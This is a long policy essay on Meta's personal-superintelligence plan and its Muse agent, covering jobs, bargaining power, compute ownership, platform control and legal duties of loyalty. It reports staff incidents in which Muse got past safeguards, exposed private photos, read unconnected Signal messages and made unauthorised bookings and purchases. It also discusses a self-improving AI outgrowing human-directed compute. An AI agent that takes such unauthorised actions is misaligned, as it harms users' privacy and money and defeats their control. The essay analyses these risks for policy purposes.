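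The layoffs of May 2026 were much larger, at 8,000 people. Meta told staff that they would make the company more efficient and help offset its other investments, the largest of which is AI infrastructure. In January Meta had forecast at least $115 billion of capital spending for the year. If each departing employee had cost $400,000 a year, the layoffs would save $3.2 billion a year, less than 3% of that. Still, the layoffs suggest that scarce compute could harm workers in a way Zuckerberg's argument leaves out. He expects companies to keep people in their jobs because compute is too valuable to spend on replacing them, but a company may also cut staff to help pay for compute, whether or not AI can do their work.

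Meta is also creating work in the skilled trades. Its essay describes America's Workforce Academy, which offers free training and guaranteed jobs in the areas where Meta is building data centres. Electricians and carpenters are in short supply, so these may well be good jobs. They are less obviously useful to a 50-year-old copywriter in New York, who would have to learn a trade, move to somewhere like rural Louisiana and hope that construction lasted long enough to justify the change.

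## Bargaining power if wages fall

In 2023 Hollywood's screenwriters stopped work for 148 days and won limits on how studios could use AI. The studios gave way partly because they couldn't make new shows without writers. If AI could have written the shows, the strike would have saved the studios money. So if AI makes people's work less valuable, they could lose both income and one of their main ways of putting pressure on companies and governments.

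### Why it matters to be needed

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply this reasoning to whole societies. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and governments give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People influence them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because these systems need human work and judgment to function.
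3. If AI replaces that work and judgment, both kinds of influence weaken. A person without wages also has less to spend.
4. Where an organization already profits from harming people, AI may help it do so more effectively.
5. Problems in one system spread to the others. For example, a company that grows rich through automation can spend more on lobbying.
6. If all of this happens together, people may become unable to command resources or change outcomes, and eventually even to meet their basic needs.

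People have influence without trying, and it is easy to overlook because every society has had it. Pay for work has made up around 60% of the American economy for over a century. Governments also need people to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the army, and police officers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. AI could weaken all of these checks without anyone plotting to seize power, if each company automated simply because its competitors were doing so.

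Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that powerful organizations invest in people because people bring in money and can threaten an organization's hold on power. A government builds schools partly because educated people earn more and pay more tax. Parents may always want human teachers, but Drago and Laine doubt that governments would keep funding schools whose pupils will never earn anything.

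Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. They would see it as a sign that the curse had begun if governments came to depend on taxes from AI companies as heavily as some now depend on oil. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country (the OECD's members are mostly rich countries).

But being needed has never been enough by itself to give workers power. Plantation owners needed the people they enslaved, and Qatar depends on migrant workers who have very little political power. Workers have leverage when they can also leave, organize or vote. Votes can protect even people whose work nobody needs. Retired Americans can't go on strike, but they have defended their public pensions for decades. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that those retirees live in a country where working people still pay most of the taxes and staff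 the army. The retirees' success doesn't show that votes would be enough if nobody's work were needed.

People might also stop the process before it went that far. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. But workers would not all lose their leverage at once. Accountants who had lost their jobs might ally with electricians whom AI could not yet replace, and together they could demand a tax or a legal limit. The electricians might decline, though, if they preferred cheaper accounting.

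### The evidence from oil states

Countries that depend on oil revenue come closest to having a government that doesn't need its people's work. Political scientists call them rentier states because most of their revenue comes from a resource and relatively little from taxes on what citizens earn. Their records vary widely.

Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were very poor in the 1970s, and each then had a single autocratic ruler for decades. Their resource income between 1995 and 2014 was similar, at slightly more than $8,000 per person. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, but in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109.

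Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share oil money when they fear for their survival. Oman's sultan took power in 1970 during a rebellion in the south of the country, so he had reason to win people over. Most Omanis weren't needed to produce the oil, but they could still withhold their obedience. Drago and Laine doubt that this kind of leverage would survive advanced AI, because a government could use AI to detect a revolt early and drones to suppress it. They add that a ruler who has bought off a revolt can return to repression later.

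Norway, the best-known exception, was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil, and it has shared the proceeds widely. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. This suggests that a country should build strong institutions before the money arrives.

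Norway is a poor test of a society that no longer needs workers. Oil provides about 30% of its government's revenue, compared with 75% in Saudi Arabia, and most working-age Norwegians have jobs, so they can strike as well as vote. Norway shows that a democracy can manage a windfall, but not that it would stay responsive to its citizens if AI did nearly all the work.

Researchers also disagree about whether oil causes bad government. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found that greater reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Badly governed countries may depend on oil because few other industries can succeed there. If so, the comparison with oil gives less reason to expect AI revenue to ruin a country that is well governed today.

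### What people could still withhold

Central automation with transfers would replace lost wages but could weaken people's bargaining power further. Kulveit and colleagues argue that redistribution moves the burden onto the state. People would lose the influence they had as workers and taxpayers, and the government would gain economic leverage over them. For example, someone who lives on a monthly payment might stay away from a protest if officials could suspend the payment. This risk would depend largely on how the payments were designed.

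Personal superintelligence avoids this problem if Zuckerberg is right about jobs, because people who still earn wages can go on strike. If he is wrong, people would have only their votes, their AI agents and whatever they owned. The table compares how secure different sources of income and capability would be.

| What people have | Who could take it away | What that would cost them |
|---|---|---|
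| Wages | An employer | The worker's output, which the employer could replace cheaply once AI could do the job |
| Transfers | A government | Votes and perhaps unrest, though it would save money |
| Access to a rented agent | The supplier, or a government that gives it orders | One customer's fees, or nothing on a free tier. A mass cut-off would cost far more |
| Shares | A government, through seizure or heavy taxes | Court cases, compensation in many countries, and the confidence of other investors |
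| Compute at home | Someone who physically removes it | A search of each home, though newer models may soon make the machine obsolete |

Unlike a basic income, shares would give a cleaner powerful allies, because a government that seized hers would alarm rich shareholders too. But few people own enough shares to live on, let alone to influence a company. A computer at home gives its owner control, but probably not an income.

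Access to a free agent could be less secure than it looks, because free users are valuable to Meta mainly because they buy things. Advertising and merchants' fees would bring in little from people with nothing to spend. If wages collapsed, Meta would have less reason to keep offering a good free agent just when people most needed one.

### Whether an agent adds leverage

In Meta's essay, Zuckerberg expects people with superintelligent agents to start companies and to check the power of businesses and governments. For example, if a landlord raised the rent in a building with 300 flats today, most tenants would pay, because organizing takes weeks of unpaid work. With superintelligent agents, the tenants could compare leases, find out that the increase breaks a local law and arrange for everyone to withhold the extra rent on the same day.

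Tenants who can withhold rent together have leverage even if their jobs are easy to automate, as long as they have the money to pay rent. AI agents make it much easier for people to act together. This helps those who have money, work or votes to bargain with, but it helps less if the other side no longer wants anything from them.

Votes keep their legal force when wages fall, so personal agents may help people most in politics. An agent could read a 900-page budget and tell a disabled voter which clause cuts her benefits. Kulveit and colleagues worry that elections could continue while laws became too complex for people to understand and officials left the real decisions to AI. Good personal agents would at least make the laws easier to understand.

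Starting a company could also free people from employers. Drago and Laine agree that AI has made this easier, but they don't expect the advantage to last, because investors could eventually launch hundreds of AI-run start-ups without looking for human founders. Employers would have agents too. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in Futurism, argues that business owners with a personal superintelligence "will personally choose to automate others' work".

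An agent can also make its user dependent on its supplier. If an agent has handled a plumber's bookings, invoices and customer complaints for five years, the supplier has far more leverage over him than he has over it. If it closed his account, he might lose a month's work, while it would lose a $20 subscription. He would be much safer if he could take all his records to a rival, although he would still depend on the few companies able to run the best agents. Whether his agent would help him organize against its supplier depends on who controls its behaviour.

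Despite their warnings, Drago and Laine agree with Zuckerberg that agents should be aligned to individual users and that AI should not be confined to a few labs. But they want people to have "owned rather than borrowed power", so they favour open models, data that people control themselves and, eventually, a powerful AI chip in every home. They would also ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards. Drago has a commercial interest in some of these ideas because he co-founded Workshop Labs, a start-up whose approach to privacy he discusses in Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025).

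In the economy they hope for, each agent would earn money for one person, and the state would tax that person's income. This would give the government a reason to care about its citizens again, but only as long as the person's judgment or local knowledge made the agent more productive. If the agent did just as well without the person, the government could collect the same tax from the agent's supplier.

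### Who owns the compute

Most people own little or none of the equipment that this plan would require. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google owned about a quarter of the total, according to Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026). Meta came fourth, with the equivalent of about 2.25 million H100s, the Nvidia data-centre chip that Epoch AI uses as its unit of compute. Another Epoch AI estimate puts chipmakers' worldwide sales at the equivalent of roughly 20 million H100s, which makes Meta's share about 11%.

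These figures are approximate, because Epoch AI has to infer many purchases from company accounts and analysts' reports. They also measure ownership rather than use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, and Meta rents some too. Even leading AI labs therefore depend partly on other companies' equipment, and can lose access to it when their contracts end.

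Dividing all 20 million equally would give every 400 people one H100, or about three and a half minutes of chip time per person a day. Each person could get more use than that, because one chip can answer many people's requests at the same time. But there still wouldn't be enough for everyone to have an agent that thinks hard all day, so somebody has to decide who gets more.

### The auction for extra compute

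Zuckerberg's answer is a planned auction of extra compute, which is meant to direct capacity to what people value most. But what people bid depends on how much money they have as well as how much they want the compute.

Suppose Meta has one block of compute left to sell. A patient with a rare disease wants her agent to compare her test results with thousands of published cases, but she can afford at most $40. A trading firm bids $400 because it expects to make $500 from using the compute. The firm gets it, even if the patient needs it far more. Economists would call this result efficient because the firm gains enough to compensate her and still come out ahead, even though nobody has to compensate her.

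Suppose the patient had received that block as her share of a public allotment. She could use it herself, or sell it to the firm for perhaps $300 and buy another on a quieter night. The auction would be the same, but she would have something the firm wanted. How fair the auction is therefore depends heavily on what people own beforehand. If wages fell and profits rose, bids from people who lived on wages would count for even less.

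Zuckerberg promises the lowest price possible, but that price may still be high. An auction can only find the lowest price at which there is enough compute for everyone willing to pay it. Meta would also decide how much compute to offer, and it could sometimes earn more by offering less, unless customers could easily switch to a competitor.

Zuckerberg could fairly reply that if Meta's staff chose between the patient and the trader, they would be making the kind of central judgment about values that he objects to. High bids could also pay for new data centres and the free version, and the patient might get her block for $10 at three in the morning. Meta could reserve some capacity for medical research, or a government could give patients vouchers. Either would require someone to decide who qualifies, but health systems already make such decisions.

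### The promise to devote most compute to people

Zuckerberg relies on compute allocation for safety as well. He expects self-improving AI systems to direct their own goals, so he wants Meta, other labs and cloud companies to keep the "significant majority" of compute for people's goals.

But people's agents may not have most of the intelligence even if they have most of the compute. Suppose they get 90% of the compute and a self-improving AI gets 10%. If that AI learns to get 100 times as much intelligence out of each chip, it will have about 11 times as much as all the people's agents combined. With only 1% of the compute, it would still roughly match the agents running on the other 99%. Zuckerberg accepts that a self-improving AI on a fraction of the world's compute could conceivably outweigh everyone else and become "the singular superintelligence we fear".

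Zuckerberg's plan could still work if improvements spread quickly. If Meta immediately gave the same methods to everyone's agents, people would again direct 90% of the intelligence. He expects companies to copy one another's innovations within months, but that could be too slow. If efficiency doubled every month, a two-month delay would give the self-improving AI a fourfold advantage, enough for a fifth of the compute to match the other four-fifths. He suggests that several labs might reach self-improvement at about the same time, so their systems could check one another, but he admits that nobody can count on those systems being benevolent.

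It would also be hard to tell whether Meta was keeping its promise. Meta uses much of its compute to choose advertisements and recommend posts, and Zuckerberg doesn't say whether that counts as serving people's goals. Training a new model could both serve users and help the AI improve itself. Meta doesn't publish how it divides its compute among these purposes. In September 2026, Epoch AI began estimating how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and running their models (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). These estimates are a useful start, but "research" could mean engineers testing an idea or an AI rewriting its own code.

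An auditor with access to Meta's records could probably do better if Meta first defined the categories and said whether "majority" refers to its own compute or to the combined total of all the companies involved. If the promise applies only to the combined total, one company could use nearly all of its compute for self-improvement without breaking it.

Nothing in the essay enforces the promise. Zuckerberg sets no penalty for breaking it and names no other company that has agreed to it. He gives Meta's directors a say over model releases but not over how the company divides its compute. If a self-improving system shows signs of harmful behaviour, he wants labs to "coordinate and adjust appropriately". By his own account, a lab that cuts back while its rivals carry on will fall behind, so each has a strong reason to wait for the others.

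Governments could enforce the promise, for example by requiring audits of large data centres and fining companies that exceed a limit on self-improvement, but Zuckerberg does not propose this. Users could punish Meta by leaving, but they would first have to know it had broken the promise. If Meta moved a tenth of the compute from users' agents to a self-improving AI, users might notice only slightly slower answers.

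## Who controls a personal agent that a platform supplies

Someone who asks Muse to renew her car insurance decides what she wants and what she will pay, but Meta decides how the agent works. More than a year before Muse came out, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar warned in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) that agents like this would extend the power of platforms, the companies that stand between users and the products, services or people they want.

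Their argument starts with intermediaries in general, which they compare in three ways:

- An intermediary can be a representative, who acts for one side, or a go-between, who moves back and forth between both. A lawyer should be a representative, while a matchmaker is a go-between.
- It can advance the interests of the people it deals with, or its own, or a third party's. This affects how much it takes from each exchange.
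- It can carry whatever the two sides want to send each other, or decide what they are able to do. A postal service delivers almost any letter, but a dating app chooses whom its users can meet.

Kapoor and colleagues describe today's platforms as self-interested go-betweens that decide what the people they connect can do. For example, eBay detects and blocks buyers and sellers who try to swap contact details. A "platform agent" is an AI agent that a platform company designs and controls in the same way. The alternative is an "agent advocate", which its user controls and which represents only that user.

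### Why platform agents come first

Kapoor and colleagues expect most agents to become platform agents unless somebody intervenes. The few platforms that dominate the digital economy can offer an agent to the billions of users they already have. They have also spent billions on AI and want a return. Start-ups could offer something different, but many would rather become the next platform, and the incumbents can buy or undercut the rest.

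Muse fits this prediction so far. According to a Reuters investigation in The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d!*, Meta promoted it heavily to the more than 3.6 billion people who use Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. No start-up could promote an agent to so many people so cheaply.

Kapoor and colleagues predict four kinds of harm. An agent that had read someone's messages for years could work out what persuades her in particular. Platforms today guess from statistics about large groups, and most people ignore most targeted advertisements. The agent could also favour the supplier's own products, or those of paying sellers, and a user who left all her shopping to it would rarely see what else was on sale. If it read the news for her, it would choose both the stories and how to describe them. And it could enforce the platform's rules in advance by declining to write a post that a social network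 might otherwise delete.

The early complaints about Muse concern mistakes and overreach more than deliberate steering. The predictions describe what a supplier could do and would often profit from doing, but they are not evidence that it has done so.

### What an agent advocate would need

An agent advocate would run on its user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. It could merge her feeds from several social networks, or hold one group chat for friends who use different messaging apps, so that leaving any one network would cost her less. Kapoor and colleagues think this requires three things:

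1. People need capable open models and affordable compute that no platform owns. Kapoor and colleagues want democratic governments to help pay for them, because a company like Meta could write a licence that forbids agents from drawing revenue away from its platforms.
2. Agents need common standards. Credentials would identify an agent and whoever is accountable for it, shared protocols would let agents from different makers communicate, and clearinghouses would check their transactions for fraud and collusion.
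3. Regulators need to stop platforms from blocking users' agents, and make sure that users can take their data elsewhere.

They admit that nobody yet knows how to guarantee an agent's loyalty, and that a small company might attract customers with an honest agent and then turn it into a platform agent. They also acknowledge that earlier attempts to decentralize the internet have often failed. Convenience may matter most, since hundreds of millions of people already choose chatbots run by large companies even though there are alternatives.

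Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service*, make a similar case with more emphasis on engineering. They give three reasons why a platform cannot be a trusted agent. It sees only what people do inside its own app, it can act only there, and it profits from keeping them there. Their alternative does its private reasoning on the user's device and shares as little as possible with the cloud. (Two of the eleven authors work for Huawei, which sells phones.)

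Muse has largely overcome the first two limits, since it can read a user's email and calendar and make bookings with companies unaffiliated with Meta. Greater ability doesn't solve the remaining problem of incentives. Zhang and colleagues write that a better model is "a stronger amplifier of its objective", so if Meta rewarded Muse for purchases, a more intelligent Muse would be better at selling.

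### Muse as a test case

Each user's Muse runs on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in Meta's cloud, so it can keep working after the user closes the app. Meta built Muse on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, according to Finance.ua's *Meta запустила ШІ-агента Muse*. Users link Muse to other services through "connectors". Asianet Newsable's *META Launches Personal AI Assistant Designed To Handle Everyday Tasks* lists connectors for Google Workspace, Ticketmaster, OpenTable, Instagram and WhatsApp, and says users can ask Muse to build more for other apps.

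The Paypers reported that companies in Britain, such as Marks & Spencer and easyJet, have agreed to give Muse access to their apps. If a shop has no connector, Muse uses its website instead. For payments, Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) names Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe.

A second AI system, called Sentinel, reviews each action Muse proposes and allows it, blocks it or asks the user, according to Axios. A user can let Muse read her email but not send any, or limit a permission to one task, one transaction or a period of time. Meta's executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small step start approving without looking, so Muse asks only about the more sensitive ones. This compromise is sensible. It helps protect users from Muse's mistakes, but Sentinel can't protect them from Meta because Meta writes its rules.

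Only adults may use Muse. The 10 million people who had activated it in the United States and Canada were fewer than 0.3% of Meta's users, and only about 2.5 million used it every day. It therefore still has little power over people's lives. The rules would be much harder to change for an agent that a billion people depended on.

### What employees reported

Meta's staff tested Muse before the launch, with mixed results. According to Finance.ua, citing Reuters, one tester reported that Muse got past its safeguards and exposed private photos from iCloud while trying to identify toys in pictures of a children's party. Another found that it stopped checking for tickets after 15 minutes.

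Reuters later reviewed more than two dozen internal posts about unwanted actions since the launch. Muse sent one employee two bank balances during a chat about fishing, although he had never discussed banking with it. Another reported that it had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. A third said it had signed his dog up for insurance at $888 a month instead of the previous $200, according to UA.News' *Meta employees report possible Muse access to Signal chats*.

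Meta called these isolated incidents and said it had already dealt with the problem. It said the model had hallucinated, or invented, many of the messages that seemed to come from other people's accounts. Reuters could not establish whether the bank balances were real. Meta also told Ars Technica that employees test unreleased versions of Muse, so their posts may overstate what customers experience.

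One report is harder to dismiss because outsiders reproduced it. Muse reminded an employee to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging app she had not connected to Muse. Reuters then ran tests with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute. On an Android phone, Muse read Signal messages through its permission to see notifications. On an Apple laptop, it used screenshots and accessibility tools. An iPhone blocked the same requests.

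Meta says Muse can access other apps only with permissions that people explicitly grant, but a colleague of the employee found that access to Android notifications had been on by default. A person may also click "allow" so that an agent can remind her of appointments, without realizing that it can then read her sister's messages. In that case, the supplier decides how much her permission covers.

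The Straits Times reported that Apple restricted the tools on its laptops the same week, which effectively closed that route. Apple's restriction supports Zuckerberg's belief that powerful institutions can check one another, but it also meant that users depended on one large company to protect them from another.

### Who pays for a mistake

Under Meta's terms, users are responsible for what Muse does. The American terms also limit Meta's liability to $250, except for fraud, gross negligence or deliberate misconduct, according to a Politico comparison that El Balad's *بوليتيكو* summarizes. If Muse made the dog insurance mistake for an American customer, $250 would cover just over a third of the first month's extra cost. The customer might not recover even that, because the terms exclude losses from unintended or unauthorized actions as far as the law allows.

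The British terms have no such limit. After weeks of talks with the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, Meta changed them so that it must provide Muse with "reasonable skill and care", as Media Drum World's *Meta Muse AI shopper* (2026) reports from WIRED. No court has yet decided what this standard requires of an AI agent. Still, users of the same Meta product have much stronger rights in one country than in another, and regulators seem to be the main reason.

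The Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's financial regulator, said Meta had declined its request for a joint test of Muse in the regulator's "sandbox", where companies try out products under supervision. Such a test normally takes weeks or months to arrange, and Meta had told the regulator about its plans only a month earlier. Meta said it had "engaged constructively" with the relevant regulators.

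In the same sandbox, a different agent bought nine small pizzas with a customer's money. Limits agreed with Lloyds Bank capped its spending per transaction and per month, and it never received the customer's security details. Muse asks for approval before a purchase, but Media Drum World points out that a card number has no such limit built in. A bank-enforced limit would still hold if the agent or its supplier failed. An approval button gives less protection, and a customer who taps it by mistake may find it harder to get her money back.

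### The powers that Meta keeps

Muse's users choose its tasks, its name and many of its permissions. Meta keeps at least six powers over how it works:

- It trains the model, so it decides what Muse tends to recommend and which requests it refuses.
- It chooses the default settings, which most people never change.
- It sets the price and the limits of the free version.
- It can suspend an account, which would leave the user without the agent's help and possibly without its records.
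- It can update the agent, for example to use new data or ask for approval less often.
- It decides which services get a connector and on what terms, although those services can refuse.

Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) warns businesses that a supplier's general right to update a service may give it considerable discretion. For example, a shop might be happy for an agent to check the status of an order, but want to decide separately whether a later version may also request refunds. The shop can put this in a contract, but an individual user can usually only accept the new version or stop using the agent.

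According to the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), British regulators have asked companies to assess whether each change to an agent complies with the law, and Meta agreed to a voluntary scheme under which it reports to the data protection regulator as Muse develops. The scheme is useful, but Meta could presumably withdraw from it.

The table compares Muse with Meta's open model Muse Glimmer, run at home, and with a hypothetical agent from an independent company that has a legal duty to be loyal to its users.

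| | Muse in Meta's cloud | Muse Glimmer on the user's computer | Independent agent with a duty of loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values and refusals | Meta decides | Meta trains them in, but the user can change them | The supplier decides, in the user's interest and within the law |
| Defaults | Meta chooses, and users can change many | The user, or the maker of the software around the model | The supplier, which must be able to justify them |
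| Price | Free, $20 or $100 a month | The cost of a computer and electricity | Probably a fee, with any payments from sellers disclosed |
| Suspension | Meta can close the account | Nobody can switch off the copy remotely | The supplier can stop, but should give notice and hand over records |
| Updates | Meta decides | The user decides whether to install them, if Meta makes any | The supplier, which must explain important changes |
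| Connections | Meta and the other services | The other services, which may block it | The other services, unless the law requires access |
| Compensation for mistakes | At most $250 in many American cases, no fixed limit in Britain | Usually none | Damages, and repayment of secret commissions |

Open weights give users the most control. At four bits per parameter, Muse Glimmer is about 15 gigabytes, so a user can easily keep a copy. She could also remove its refusals, which helps people with bad intentions too.

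But she would have to set up the agent and keep the computer running, and a small model is likely to make more mistakes than the best hosted ones. The independent agent could run on better hardware, but its users would again have to rely on a company. Neither agent could force a bank to let it in. Some banks and retailers already block agents, and they might make exceptions only for a well-known supplier like Meta. A good model therefore frees users from Meta's control over values, price and suspension, but only partly from its influence over which agents can connect.

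### Why a benevolent supplier can still dominate

Even if Meta never abused these powers, the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit would still say that its users lack an important kind of freedom. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argued that people are free when nobody dominates them, meaning that nobody can interfere in their choices without having to consider their interests. On this view, a slave with a kind master is unfree even if he lives as he pleases for years, because he does so only with his master's permission.

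In *Just Freedom* (2014), Pettit uses the example of Nora from Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband Torvald indulges her in nearly everything but forbids her to eat macaroons. Law and custom in nineteenth-century Norway allowed him to forbid almost anything else as well, so Nora has to keep him in a good mood.

A woman who sells jewellery on Instagram and runs her business with Muse could be in a similar position. Meta has always treated her well. She thinks its fee on merchants is unfair and would like to say so publicly, but she stays quiet because she worries that her account might suffer. Meta may not even know that she exists, but she has changed her behaviour because of what it could do to her.

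The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer object that freedom depends on how likely interference is, so if Meta will almost certainly never suspend her, she has lost almost no freedom. Pettit answers that a low probability is not enough if it depends on the goodwill of the powerful, because goodwill can change. Meta's changes of mind about open models give this answer some support, because users had no say in them, though Meta may have had good reasons each time.

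In Pettit's theory, a court that orders Meta to close a fraudster's account interferes with him but does not dominate him, because citizens control the laws and he can appeal to judges. So Meta would dominate its users less if it had to give reasons for a suspension and an independent body could reverse it.

Competition could also help. In *Exit Left* (2017), the political theorist Robert Taylor argues that people escape domination when they can easily leave for something just as good. Torvald would have had much less power if Nora could have divorced him easily and earned a living. Kapoor and colleagues also want users to be able to make a credible threat to leave.

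The cost of switching sets a rough limit on the supplier's power. Suppose another agent is as good as Muse, but moving everything to it would take the jeweller ten hours, each worth $20 to her. Meta could then make Muse up to $200 worse for her, through higher prices or poorer advice, before she would gain by switching. If a data portability law cut the move to one hour, the limit would fall to $20.

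This reply is strong for powers that customers notice, such as power over the price, but weaker for practices that all the suppliers share. If every leading agent took hidden commissions from hotels, switching agents would not help. The jeweller would also lose more than ten hours if most of her customers were on a network that her new agent could not use.

### The dispute over WhatsApp

A platform can decide which rivals reach its users, as Meta did with WhatsApp. In October 2025, Meta changed its terms for businesses on WhatsApp to exclude companies whose main product is a general-purpose AI assistant, from 15 January 2026. A travel company could still use AI to answer its customers. But OpenAI and Microsoft had to withdraw ChatGPT and Copilot, while Meta's own assistant stayed.

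Meta said it had designed the service for businesses that talk to their customers, and that chatbots strained its systems. It also pointed out that people could reach rival assistants in many other ways, including through the assistants' own apps. But an assistant inside an app that people already open many times a day has a large advantage. Muse now has that advantage too, because it works directly within WhatsApp.

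Italy's competition authority was already investigating how Meta had built its assistant into WhatsApp. In December 2025 it ordered Meta to suspend the new terms in Italy while the case continued. The European Commission opened its own case that month for the rest of the European Economic Area. In February 2026 the Commission told Meta that the exclusion appeared to break competition rules and that it intended to order interim measures. Meta responded in March by offering to let rival chatbots back onto WhatsApp in Europe for a year in return for a fee. At that point neither authority had made a final decision on whether Meta had broken the law.

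A fee can keep rivals out almost as well as a ban. At five cents a message, a customer who received 40 messages a day would cost a rival $60 a month, three times the price of a $20 subscription. Meta would effectively be paying the same fee to itself. But carrying rivals' messages on WhatsApp costs Meta money, so a fee that only covered that cost would be reasonable.

The Italian order took effect before most of the damage was done, which is unusually fast for competition law. More recently, in Britain, Meta planned new terms that could let it use material from the websites of news publishers and other businesses to develop its AI products. It delayed the terms after talks with the CMA, then paused them to consult the industry. The CMA has opened an investigation but has not yet reached a conclusion. In these cases the threat of legal action limited Meta's power to change its terms, at least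 for a while, which most individual users could not have done by leaving.

### The promise that Meta's directors will decide

Zuckerberg's promise to let Meta's independent directors approve its safety criteria for new models could make a difference. Directors can ask awkward questions, and an executive who wanted to release a risky model would have to explain why it met criteria that the directors had approved in writing.

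But approving criteria is a narrower power than approving a release. Suppose the directors agree that Meta may not release a model that gives "substantial" help to hackers. Someone still has to test each model and decide what counts as substantial. If Meta's managers do both, the directors will depend on them for nearly everything they know about each model.

Zuckerberg controls who sits on the board because he holds shares that carry ten votes each, which give him roughly 60% of the votes with about 13% of the company. He might hesitate to remove a director who disagreed with him, since a public resignation over safety would be embarrassing and could alarm customers and regulators. The board can therefore delay a decision and draw public attention to it, which is useful, but it can't overrule him if he is determined to go ahead.

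Meta's record on oversight is mixed. Shareholders sued its directors for failing to enforce the company's 2012 privacy agreement with the US government. In 2025, Zuckerberg and other current and former directors settled the case for $190 million. Meta has given outsiders real power through the Oversight Board, whose decisions about individual posts on Facebook and Instagram bind the company. However, Meta can ignore the board's advice on general policy, which affects far more people.

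The promise would be stronger if the directors hired their own evaluators and published the criteria and any exceptions. Meta could go further by letting people Zuckerberg cannot dismiss choose some of the directors. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can appoint most of the board, although a large majority of stockholders can change this arrangement. These reforms would mainly concern dangerous models, and Muse could pass every safety test while still recommending the hotel that pays Meta most.

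### A legal duty of loyalty

The law already has a way to protect people who depend on someone with more knowledge and power. Doctors, lawyers and trustees are fiduciaries, so they must put the interests of their patients, clients or beneficiaries before their own. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), the Yale law professor Jack Balkin proposed similar duties for companies that collect people's data. These companies would owe their users care, confidentiality and loyalty, though Balkin accepted that a search engine company need not owe as much as a doctor.

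Lina Khan and David Pozen disagreed in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), written before Khan headed the Federal Trade Commission. They argued that the directors of a company like Facebook already have a duty to its shareholders, and that a company that earns its money by keeping users on its site and showing them advertisements can't be loyal to both. A doctor may also be tempted to sell unnecessary treatment, but her profession isn't based on doing so. Khan and Pozen feared that a vague duty to users would make such companies look trustworthy and distract from stronger measures, such as breaking them up or restricting the advertising itself.

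Balkin replied that directors must pursue profit within the law, so a new legal duty to users would take priority, as rules on pollution or wages already do. This answers the legal point better than the practical one, because if a company earns most of its income from a conflict of interest with its users, judges would have to either forbid its main business or interpret the duty of loyalty so loosely that it meant little.

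The duty fits a personal agent better than a social network. Someone who tells Muse to book a hotel is asking Meta to act for her, which she isn't doing when she scrolls through Instagram. The law of agency has long barred human agents in this position from taking secret commissions from the other side. Zhang and colleagues likewise want an AI agent to be its user's fiduciary. Because software cannot be sued, the supplier would have to owe the duty.

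Meta's planned fee on purchases through Muse would be an early test of a duty of loyalty. A uniform fee would give Meta a reason to encourage shopping, but not to favor one shop over another. If some merchants paid 2% and others 8%, Meta would have a reason to make Muse recommend those paying 8%. A duty of loyalty could require Meta to disclose the difference and keep it from affecting Muse's recommendations.

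Britain has a stricter rule for financial advisers, who since the end of 2012 have not been allowed to take commissions from the companies whose investments they recommend to ordinary customers. The ban removed a conflict of interest, but customers then had to pay for advice themselves, and many people with small savings went without. A similar ban for agents could threaten the free tier, the part of Zuckerberg's plan that reaches the poorest users. Public funding for independent agents, or requiring suppliers to offer a cheap basic service, could help those users keep access to an agent.

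Enforcement would also be difficult, because a user who never sees the cheaper hotel will not know she has grounds to sue. When human fiduciaries profit from a deal with their clients, courts often require them to prove that it was fair. Lawmakers could place a similar burden on agents' suppliers by making them keep records of which options an agent considered and what each seller paid. The law would also have to give independent auditors access to those records, because a duty of loyalty alone would not.

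## Glasses and agents that record their users' lives

Suppose a woman asks her agent to book dinner for four on Friday. With only that request, it can find a free table. If it can read her messages, it can learn that one guest is allergic to nuts. If it also heard her tell a colleague at lunch that she was sick of Italian food, it might make exactly the booking she wanted. An agent's personal context is all the information it has about its user's life from messages, accounts, cameras, microphones and past conversations. An agent can serve its user's goals only as well as it knows the user, so Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's 2025 letter that the most useful superintelligence would be one that "knows us deeply".

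Cameras and microphones collect information that people never type. In Meta's 2026 essay, Zuckerberg describes an agent that monitors his sleep, watches him exercise and makes suggestions while he bakes with his daughter. Meta is also adding ways to reach the agent without a phone. In September it unveiled Muse Charm, a keychain-sized device, according to ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026).

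Many tasks require little information about the user. To buy a train ticket, an agent needs only a date, a destination and a way to pay. But an agent that tries to anticipate its user's wishes has a reason to record all day, because nobody can tell in advance which remarks will be useful. Anyone who wants less recording has to accept that the agent will sometimes miss a relevant remark and make a poor choice, such as booking the wrong restaurant.

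### From the camera to the advertisement

Meta has two assistants with different data rules. Meta AI is the chatbot in its apps and on its glasses, and Muse is the newer agent.

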